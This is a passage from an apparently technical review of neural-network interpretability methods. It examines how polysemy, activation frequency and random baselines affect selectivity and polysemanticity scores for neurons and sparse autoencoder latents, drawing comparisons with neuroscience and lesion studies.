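Whether the "class" latent is polysemantic at all is debatable, since a single word always activates it. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that standard scores mistake this kind of overlap for superposition. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of text in which people have labelled the meaning of each word, and chose two clearly different meanings for each. They then built four kinds of sentence pair:

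| Target words in the two sentences | Example | Words covered | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, same meaning | "bank" (money), "bank" (money) | 407 | about 40,700 |
| Same word, different meaning | "bank" (money), "bank" (river) | 407 | about 40,700 |
| Different word, same meaning | "buy", "purchase" | 251 | about 12,500 |
| Different word, different meaning | "bank", "kick" | 407 | about 40,700 |

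The synonym row covers fewer words because SemCor had to contain a suitable synonym. For each pair, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the neurons in a layer at the target word and measured how similar the two patterns were, mainly by cosine similarity. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. They summarise the difference as a *lexical contribution ratio*:

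R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

If sharing a word adds w to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds m, then R = (w − m)/(w + m), and the share of overlap that comes from word form is (1 + R)/2, not R itself. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form's share fell from about 87 to 65 percent. In Llama-2 70B, R averaged 0.45, for a share of about 73 percent.

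This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive. The paper supports this by reporting that the interaction between them was below 0.04 in every model. That is small compared with GPT-2's average gap of 0.119 between same-word and synonym pairs, but an interaction close to 0.04 would be nearly as large as the entire 0.041 gap in Llama-2 70B.

Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the overlap doesn't come only from the models' input. A model starts with a fixed vector for each token, whatever the token means in context. For GPT-2, R is 0.71 for these starting vectors, only slightly higher in the first layer (0.74), and below 0.71 in every later layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, which read the words on both sides of the target, R is below its starting value even in the first layer. These figures fit a simpler account, in which the overlap starts with the shared token and the model gradually reduces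 it as context reveals the meaning.

The ratio also depends on the inputs. When Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the test with 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.57 in the last. In the last layer, word form contributed about 3.7 times as much as meaning, compared with 1.8 times on SemCor, although they describe the two results as a close match. The tests used different words and different text, so either could explain the difference.

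### Latents that ignore the difference in meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa scored single units by calculating Cohen's d between a unit's activations for the two meanings of a word. They call a unit sense-blind if d is below 0.5 and sense-selective if it is above 2. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons were sense-selective, but 2 is a strict threshold, since researchers conventionally count 0.8 as a large effect. An on-off unit that never responded to one meaning would have to be active in more than two-thirds of the sentences with the other meaning to count as sense-selective.

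Among SAE latents active in more than 30 percent of the sentences for at least one of a word's meanings, between 18 and 36 percent were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer. A GPT-2 SAE with four times as many latents did no better. These percentages are approximate because each meaning had only about ten sentences. With so few, a latent that doesn't distinguish between the meanings would still get a d of 0.5 or more about 28 percent of the time.

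Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is latent 5132 in a GPT-2 SAE. Its automatically generated label describes words that intensify a sound or a scale, yet it is active on 47.5 percent of all inputs. It was sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". They conclude that it encodes word form.

However, "word form" is a doubtful description, because a latent that responds alike to hundreds of unrelated words can't identify any of them. Activation frequency could also explain the count. If an on-off latent switched on at random for 47.5 percent of the target words, it would be active in more than 30 percent of the sentences for both meanings, with a d below 0.5, for about half of the words. That half is about 220 words, close to the 232 observed. The example is good evidence that the label is wrong, but not that the latent tracks words.

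The neuron results are better evidence for word-form units. Without using information about meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa identified neurons that responded consistently to one word and differently to others. Of these, 67 percent were sense-blind and only 0.1 percent were sense-selective. With about ten sentences per meaning, roughly 72 percent would fall below 0.5 if none responded differently to different meanings, so most of these neurons probably respond to the word itself.

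Fixing neurons at their average values gave more mixed evidence. In GPT-2, doing this to neurons selective for the second meaning raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on the others. For neurons selective for the first meaning, the figures were 0.55 and −0.10. But fixing randomly chosen neurons lowered perplexity on the first meaning's sentences by 0.64, a change of similar size, so only the result for the second meaning clearly stands out.

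### What counts as polysemantic

Ait Hou and Hwa accept that superposition exists, and that neurons active for every meaning of a word probably do something useful by representing the word before the model determines which meaning applies. But they argue that such neurons are not evidence of superposition, because the model hasn't had to fit two unrelated concepts into one neuron. A neuron for the word "bank" is monosemantic if a concept is defined as a word, but polysemantic if it is defined as a meaning. Whoever selects and labels the inputs for a polysemanticity score makes this choice.

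It is less clear how often the distinction matters in ordinary text. Among pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent shared a word. Ait Hou and Hwa caution that this figure applies only to words with several meanings. The figure also depends on how many same-word pairs the test contains. If the pairs with different meanings were split equally between same-word and different-word pairs, as in their main experiment, 50 percent of the pairs that activated a randomly responding neuron would share a word. Two random passages of ordinary text that activate a neuron would share a target word much less often.

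Their correction had a smaller effect. It lowers a neuron's polysemanticity score if the neuron is among the 50 best detectors of a word, and in GPT-2 it reclassified between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic. They consider this a conservative lower bound. The correction needs labelled meanings, so researchers can't yet apply it to ordinary text.

### A benchmark built from ambiguous words

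Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, use ambiguous words to test SAEs. Their benchmark, PS-Eval, contains 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word. In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half it has different meanings, as when one context is about astronauts. The researchers add the start of a definition after each context, such as "The space means", and record which latent is most active on the target word. A good SAE should have the same top latent for both contexts if the word's meaning is the same, and different top latents if it differs.

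*Specificity* is the share of different-meaning pairs whose top latents differ. Minegishi and colleagues warn against using it alone, because an SAE with random activations reaches the maximum score. Their standard GPT-2 SAE has 24,576 latents, so two chosen at random would almost never match. They recommend accuracy or F1 as safer measures. The table shows how two useless SAEs would score.

| Top latent in the two contexts | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
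|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random each time | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always the same for a given word | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The second row could come from latents that detect word forms and ignore meaning, or from one latent that is the most active on every token. Either would get an F1 of 0.67, so an SAE that never separates meanings gets a higher F1 than one that separates them at random. Both have chance-level accuracy. This matters for the paper's finding that ordinary ReLU SAEs beat two newer designs, JumpReLU and TopK, because that ranking uses F1.

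PS-Eval and the study of sense-blind latents can give different results for the same SAE. PS-Eval considers only the top latent, whereas Ait Hou and Hwa counted every latent active in more than 30 percent of a meaning's sentences, or 15 to 34 latents per word in GPT-2. The top latent could therefore distinguish astronauts from teeth while several others responded equally to both. Accuracy on PS-Eval rose with SAE size until the SAE had about 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, but in Ait Hou and Hwa's study, quadrupling the number of latents didn't reduce the share that were sense-blind.

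Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning. The added words "The space means" could make this more likely by activating latents for definitions, which would be the same in both contexts. Minegishi and colleagues also trained their standard SAE on text from the data set behind the benchmark, which consists of short examples of ambiguous words. Those words would be less frequent in general web text, so an SAE trained on it might have fewer latents for their separate meanings.

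## Testing whether a score measures more than firing rate

Resting activity, rare activation, small samples and the choice of test text can all change a selectivity score, so researchers need controls to show where a high score comes from. An invented latent illustrates four common controls. Suppose a million tokens of text include 1,000 weather words, and the latent is active on 2,000 tokens, 600 of which are weather words. Its activation frequency is 0.2 percent, its hit rate 60 percent, its false-positive rate 0.14 percent and its precision 30 percent.

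### Shuffling the labels

The first control randomly reassigns the weather labels to tokens, keeps the activations in place and recalculates the score, usually about 1,000 times. Shuffling breaks only the link between activations and labels, so the latent's activation frequency, baseline and response strength stay the same, as does the concept's base rate. On average, two active tokens carry the label after a shuffle, which gives a precision of 0.001. Even the highest count in 1,000 shuffles would rarely exceed nine, so chance can't explain the 600 weather words in the real data.

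The shuffled analysis has to repeat every step of the real one, including the choice of concept. Suppose the researcher chose "weather" because it was the best match among 1,000 concepts of equal size. Even a randomly active latent would typically have about eight hits on its best match, enough for a class selectivity index of 0.60.

Scoring above the shuffled baseline shows that some relation exists, but not that it is strong. If only 20 of the latent's 2,000 active tokens were weather words, its precision would be 0.01, but it would still easily score above the baseline. The test is useless for kurtosis and other sparseness scores because shuffling leaves them unchanged.

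Shuffling single tokens can also exaggerate the evidence, because neighbouring tokens are related. Suppose activations and weather words both come in runs of ten that line up with each other. If a latent has 200 runs of activation placed at random, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on a run of weather words, the latent has an 18 percent chance of being active on ten or more weather words. Shuffling single tokens would put that probability at about 1 in 20,000. Shuffling whole runs or documents avoids this error.

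### Matching units on frequency

The second control compares the weather latent only with latents that are active about as often, say on 0.15 to 0.25 percent of tokens. This removes most of the effect of frequency on the score, though a wider band leaves more of it. Within this band, the excess kurtosis of latents that are simply on or off still ranges from 395 to 662, whatever they respond to.

Matching latents on frequency doesn't match the base rates of their concepts. The weather latent is active on twice as many tokens as there are weather words, so its precision couldn't exceed 0.50 even if it caught every one. A latent with the same frequency and a concept twice as common could reach 1. Latents matched on frequency can also differ in response strength. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure a latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on a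 token. In the SAEs they tested, each with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically account for 7.8 percent of the activation. They find that the most dominant latents are less interpretable and more redundant. Dominance rises with both frequency and strength, so matching on frequency is a way to isolate the part that comes from strength.

Matching discards units without a partner. Reweighting keeps them and weights the latents so that the groups have the same distribution of frequencies. Tian and colleagues used reweighting to check their finding that latents in wider SAEs miss more of the texts they should respond to. Sensitivity still fell with width, and at a given width it was still higher in SAEs with more active latents, so frequency differences don't explain either result. But when the groups barely overlap in frequency, reweighting can give a few latents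 most of the weight.

The choice of what to control for can reverse a comparison's result. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) studied SAE latents in a model for brain-wave recordings, comparing the effect of removing the alpha rhythm, a common brain wave, with that of a sham filter. Removing alpha changed the latents' activation frequencies 7.33 times as much as the sham did, averaged over 27 configurations. When the researchers adjusted the two filters to distort the signal equally, the ratio fell to 1.42. When they instead divided the original effects by the amount of spectral energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, and the sham had the larger effect per unit of energy in all 27 configurations.

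### Regressing the score on frequency

A regression uses all the latents at once. The researcher fits a line that predicts the score from frequency, usually on a logarithmic scale, and keeps the residual, which is the difference between a latent's actual and predicted scores. Suppose the fitted line for precision is

predicted precision = 0.75 + 0.2 × log₁₀(f)

For the weather latent, f is 0.002 and the prediction is 0.21, so the residual is 0.09. The latent is somewhat more precise than usual for its frequency.

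The regression removes only a trend of the shape it assumes. For a latent active on one token in 10,000, the fitted line predicts a precision of −0.05, which is impossible. Residuals are also noisier for rare latents. For a latent with a true precision of 0.30, the standard error of the measured precision is about 0.14 with ten activations and 0.01 with 2,000. A list of the largest residuals will therefore include many rare latents whose measured precision is high by chance.

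Some studies test a correlation across latents with a different shuffle, which does not control for frequency. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests whether geometric measures of a latent predict how well it can steer a model's output. It reassigns the measures among the latents 1,000 times and repeats the analysis to show how large a correlation chance would produce. But if frequency affected both the measure and the steering, their correlation would still pass this test, because the shuffle also breaks the measure's link with frequency. The paper also warns that zeros dominate the data for one of its measures, the correlation between latents' activations, because many latents never activate on its 99 reference prompts.

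### Using every threshold

The fourth control reports the hit rate and the false-positive rate at every activation threshold. Neither rate depends on the concept's base rate, and no single threshold decides the result. The weather latent might give these figures:

| Threshold | Hits | False positives | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1,400 | 60% | 0.14% | 0.30 |
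| 5 | 450 | 350 | 45% | 0.035% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 20% | 0.002% | 0.91 |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random weather word activates the latent more than a random other token, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and the weather latent scores 0.80.

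*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can find latents for given concepts, rescales this area to

100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

The weather latent would score 60. For an on-off latent, the score is 100 times the difference between the hit rate and the false-positive rate, so a latent that responds to a tenth of the instances of its concept and to nothing else scores 10. The benchmark averages this score with two others, one of which ranks the latent by how strongly it activates compared with the rest of the SAE, so the overall result still favours strong responses.

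For a rare concept, the table is more informative than the AUROC, which barely reflects differences at low false-positive rates. If the weather latent had ten times as many false positives at every threshold, its AUROC would fall only from 0.800 to 0.795, but its precision at a threshold of 0 would fall from 0.30 to 0.04.

### When the concept itself is rare

Controlling for firing rate by matching or regression can remove the difference that a score should detect. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and every concept makes up 0.1 percent of tokens. Half of the latents respond perfectly to one concept each, so each is active on 0.1 percent of tokens and has a precision of 1. The other half respond to ten unrelated concepts each, so each is active on 1 percent of tokens and has a precision of 0.1.

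No neurons in the two groups can be paired by frequency. A regression of precision on frequency fits both groups exactly, so every residual is zero. A researcher might conclude that precision measures only frequency, although one group is monosemantic and the other is not. Frequency is a consequence of selectivity here, so correcting for frequency removes the selectivity too.

The same correction would be right in a different SAE, where each of the 1,000 latents perfectly detected one concept and the concepts differed only in how common they were. Kurtosis would still rank the latents by rarity, so frequencies and scores alone can't distinguish the two situations.

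It is safer to give every concept the same share of the test inputs, which equalises the base rates. Any remaining differences in activation frequency then come from hits and false positives, which make up selectivity and so need no further correction. The two groups in the first SAE have the same hit rate, but false-positive rates of 0 and 0.9 percent. Researchers should report hit and false-positive rates separately because precision can hide this difference. In a test where half the tokens carry the concept, the ten-concept latents would still have a precision of 0.99.

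Label shuffling avoids this risk because it compares each latent's score with the same latent's score on shuffled labels. A perfect detector of a concept that makes up 0.1 percent of tokens has a precision of 1, compared with an average of 0.001 when the labels are shuffled.

### How analysis settings change the labels

In *Reliable Inference of the Encoding of Task States by Individual Neurons*, Huang, Shah and colleagues measured how much a shuffle test's outcome depends on other choices in the analysis. They imaged 692 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of eight mice on a raised circular track with two walled and two open sections. Each neuron's selectivity index was its average activity in the open sections minus its average in the walled ones, divided by the sum of the two averages. They called a neuron selective if its index fell outside the middle 95 percent of 1,000 shuffled values.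 If no neuron had any preference, about 35 of the 692 would still qualify.

They repeated this with 120 combinations of five settings:

- whether the mouse's head or its body determined which section it was in
- which version of the calcium signal to use
- the length of the time bins
- whether to match the durations of visits to the two kinds of section
- how to shuffle

For each pair of combinations, they calculated the share of neurons that kept the same label. Most of the settings substantially affected which neurons counted as selective.

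The four shuffles Huang and colleagues tested differ in how much of the signal's structure they preserve. One permutes single time points, which breaks up bursts of activity. Another shifts the whole recording by a random amount, which keeps the bursts intact. The other two move each calcium event together with the signal that follows it. Huang and colleagues recommend permuting time points and using head position, 50-millisecond bins, unmatched visits and calcium events smoothed with a two-second decay. They chose this combination because it was accurate and consistent on their own data. Permuting single tokens in text would be riskier.

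Studies also differ in which units they score. Huang and colleagues scored only neurons with more than ten calcium events. In their study of repeatability, van der Ben and colleagues scored only latents whose highest activation exceeded 0.1 for Pythia-160M or 100 for Apertus-8B, because the two models' activations differ in scale. They had to sample 300 latents from Pythia but 2,000 from Apertus to find about 250 that qualified from each model. The results for Apertus may therefore describe only about an eighth of its latents.

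### Transformers with random weights

All of these controls start from the activations of a trained model. Another kind of baseline applies the same procedure to a model with randomized weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of those models. The first version used the weights from before training. The second replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

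They also included a control that should fail. It kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

Llama 3.1 70B generated descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE and was then tested on fuzzing with those descriptions. For the largest model, the curves for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Sixteen example latents from the trained model averaged an AUROC of 0.85, and five from the noise control averaged 0.51. In the smallest models, however, random weights scored noticeably lower than trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

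Differences in average activation frequency can't explain these results, because the main experiments used TopK SAEs with exactly 32 latents active per token, and the trained and random versions of a model had SAEs of the same width. Even in a random transformer, a word such as "trainers" enters the network as the same vector every time, and the random layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find. One latent from an untrained model responds to "trainers" and another to "papers". These latents are selective in a way that is easy to describe, but the model didn't learn that selectivity.

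Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of how its total activation is distributed across tokens, which is near zero if a single token accounts for almost all of the activation. This entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract patterns, but stayed low in random models. Among latents from random models, those with higher entropy also tended to have worse descriptions, whereas some latents from the trained model had both high entropy and good scores. High entropy alone isn't evidence of abstraction, because the noise control also had high entropy.

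*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing results with those from a randomly weighted network as a standard significance test. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment that found apparent activity in a dead fish because the analysis did not correct for making many comparisons. For probing, in which a simple classifier tries to read information from a network's activations, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made others much smaller.

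### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but limited what the SAE could learn. An SAE's decoder holds the latents' directions. One baseline fixed these directions at random values. In a second, "soft-frozen" baseline, they could change only while their cosine similarity to their random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. A third baseline froze the encoder directions and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

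The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Reconstruction is the share of the variance in the model's activations that the SAE captures. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single most relevant latent, where guessing gives 0.50. The last column gives scores for attempts to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

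| SAE | Reconstruction | Concept detection | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score was a judge's accuracy in classifying 50 active and 50 inactive passages per latent. It averaged 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics can't show that latents are meaningful.

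That conclusion is too strong for some of the metrics. The main comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all of them. In 30 comparisons across three sets of model activations, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction every time, at detecting concepts 21 times and at editing facts 20 times.

The constraint on the soft-frozen decoder also leaves room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. The encoder was free to learn in both the soft-frozen and frozen decoder SAEs. Interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A high score for an SAE with a random decoder therefore doesn't mean that random activation patterns are interpretable.

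The frozen encoder is the better baseline for selectivity, because each of its latents responds to a random direction and training sets only how strong the input must be to activate it. Only about 30 percent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90. The score can therefore distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, although a substantial minority of random ones score fairly well. All these SAEs had the same width and L0, and few latents were dead in any of them, so their average activation frequencies were nearly equal.

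A separate experiment suggests that frequency affects what an SAE learns as well as how it scores. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some active thousands of times as often as others. Four types of SAE all captured 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all from among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. If the same happens in language models, latents for common concepts may be more accurate than latents for rare ones, and correcting for frequency would hide that difference.

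### Firing rate and selectivity in the auditory cortex

A score could pass all of these tests and still have little to do with what a unit contributes to the system. Sun and Barbour (2017), in *Rate, not selectivity, determines neuronal population coding accuracy in auditory cortex*, tested this link in the auditory cortex of two marmosets. Neurons there fire rapidly to many sounds just after a sound begins. Within a few hundred milliseconds, they settle to a lower rate and respond to fewer sounds. According to the usual theory, the first phase signals that a sound is present and the later, more selective phase identifies it.

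Sun and Barbour recorded 171 neurons while playing six pure tones an octave apart, 20 times each. They trained three kinds of decoder to identify the tone from the neurons' combined spikes. With short windows of equal length, decoding was more accurate in the early, less selective phase. With longer windows, both phases reached about the same accuracy. When each window contained the same total number of spikes, accuracy was almost constant throughout the sound.

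Random variation in spike counts can explain this. If spikes follow a Poisson process, which fits these neurons well, a neuron that fires at rate r for a time T has a relative error of

1 / √(rT)

A neuron firing 40 spikes per second for 50 milliseconds and one firing 10 per second for 200 milliseconds are both expected to produce two spikes, so they are equally reliable. When a simulation lowered all the neurons' rates by the same proportion and lengthened the time window to compensate, decoding accuracy stayed the same without the neurons having to become more selective.

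The title of Sun and Barbour's paper overstates its evidence. More spikes help identify which of the six tones is playing only if the neurons respond differently to different tones. The experiment compares one population at two times, so it doesn't show that unselective neurons are as useful as selective ones. The measure of selectivity also depends on firing rate, because it counts the tones that significantly raise a neuron's firing, and a weak response is less likely to be significant when there are fewer spikes.

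The six tones were easy to tell apart. In larger sets of neurons, early responses also distinguished tones an eighth or a sixteenth of an octave apart fairly well, but those tones were too short to test the later phase. The experimenters recorded the neurons at different times, so the data leave out any random variation that the neurons share. *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* (2025) supports the role of rate with recordings from several stages of the auditory pathway. Neurons with stronger responses conveyed information faster, in both the number and the timing of their spikes.

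### Training for and against selectivity

In an artificial network, researchers can change selectivity directly. Leavitt and Morcos did so in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding the class selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, an ordinary network had an average index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 percent. A moderate penalty lowered the index to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6 percent. The network was still as accurate as the ordinary one when its index was 0.12. For a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, reducing the index almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested on Tiny ImageNet, to about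 25 percent when the reward was strong.

A network could raise its selectivity index by making its units rarely active, but Leavitt and Morcos found that most units were still active on at least 80 percent of inputs after accuracy had clearly dropped. A network can also lower the index by adding a constant to a unit's output and subtracting it in the next layer. Leavitt and Morcos used a method that ignores such shifts to compare networks, and those trained against selectivity still differed more from ordinary networks than from each other. A shift therefore can't be the only change, but it could account for part of the fall in the index.

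These experiments show that image classifiers don't need highly selective units. The selective units in an ordinary network may still contribute to its performance, because a network trained under a penalty may learn to solve the problem in another way.

### Removing selective units

Researchers test a unit's function directly by removing it, which is called lesioning or ablation. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of face selectivity with the effects of lesions in a network that recognises both faces and objects. The measure that best matched the lesioning results was a ratio like the class selectivity index, but its rank correlation with them was only 0.29 in magnitude, which corresponds to about 8 percent of the variation in ranks. The ratio also classified up to 20 percent of single units as face-selective, while the other three measures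 classified at most 3 percent.

Yet the four measures were about equally good at finding units that carry information about faces. Lado and Dobs used each measure to choose 96 kernels (sets of units that apply the same filter across an image). They then trained a classifier to distinguish 100 people's faces using the kernels' activity, and accuracy was very similar for all four measures. Each measure may find useful kernels, or most kernels in the layer may contain enough information. Testing 96 random kernels would distinguish these explanations.

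Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, also lesioned units and found only a weak association between a unit's selectivity for a class and its importance for that class. Units were rarely most important for the class they were most selective for.

Other lesion studies find specialised units. Lado and Dobs chose their network because removing a particular set of kernels impairs face recognition far more than object recognition. Because lesioning identified those kernels, they show that specialised units exist, but not that a selectivity score would find them. Zhou and others provided stronger support for selectivity in a 2018 follow-up to Morcos and colleagues' work. When they removed class-selective units from an image classifier, accuracy fell for specific classes, though not always for the class that the unit preferred, and gains on other classes often left overall accuracy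 unchanged. In language models, Dalvi and others reported in 2019 that removing units selective for linguistic properties did more damage than removing less selective ones. Similarly, removing the language neurons and latents discussed earlier mainly harms the language they were selected for.

Activation frequency helps explain why the studies disagree, because removing a unit has no effect where it was already inactive. If a unit in an image classifier is active on 0.1 percent of images, removing it can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But if those images are all the examples of one class, accuracy for that class could fall to zero. Measuring only overall accuracy will therefore almost inevitably make rarely active, selective units look unimportant. Redundancy can also make a unit look unimportant, because other units may do the same job. When Amjad and others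 removed units cumulatively in a 2018 study, selectivity appeared beneficial, although removing units one at a time had suggested otherwise.

For the weather latent, a fair lesion test would measure the damage separately on the 600 weather words and the 1,400 other tokens that activate it. The test would also have to include later tokens, because in a language model a change at one position can affect the predictions that follow. If removing the latent harmed only the predictions involving weather words, its false positives would have little effect on the model's output. If it harmed both groups equally, the latent would probably have a second function, and its precision of 0.30 would be a good reason to doubt that it is specific to weather.
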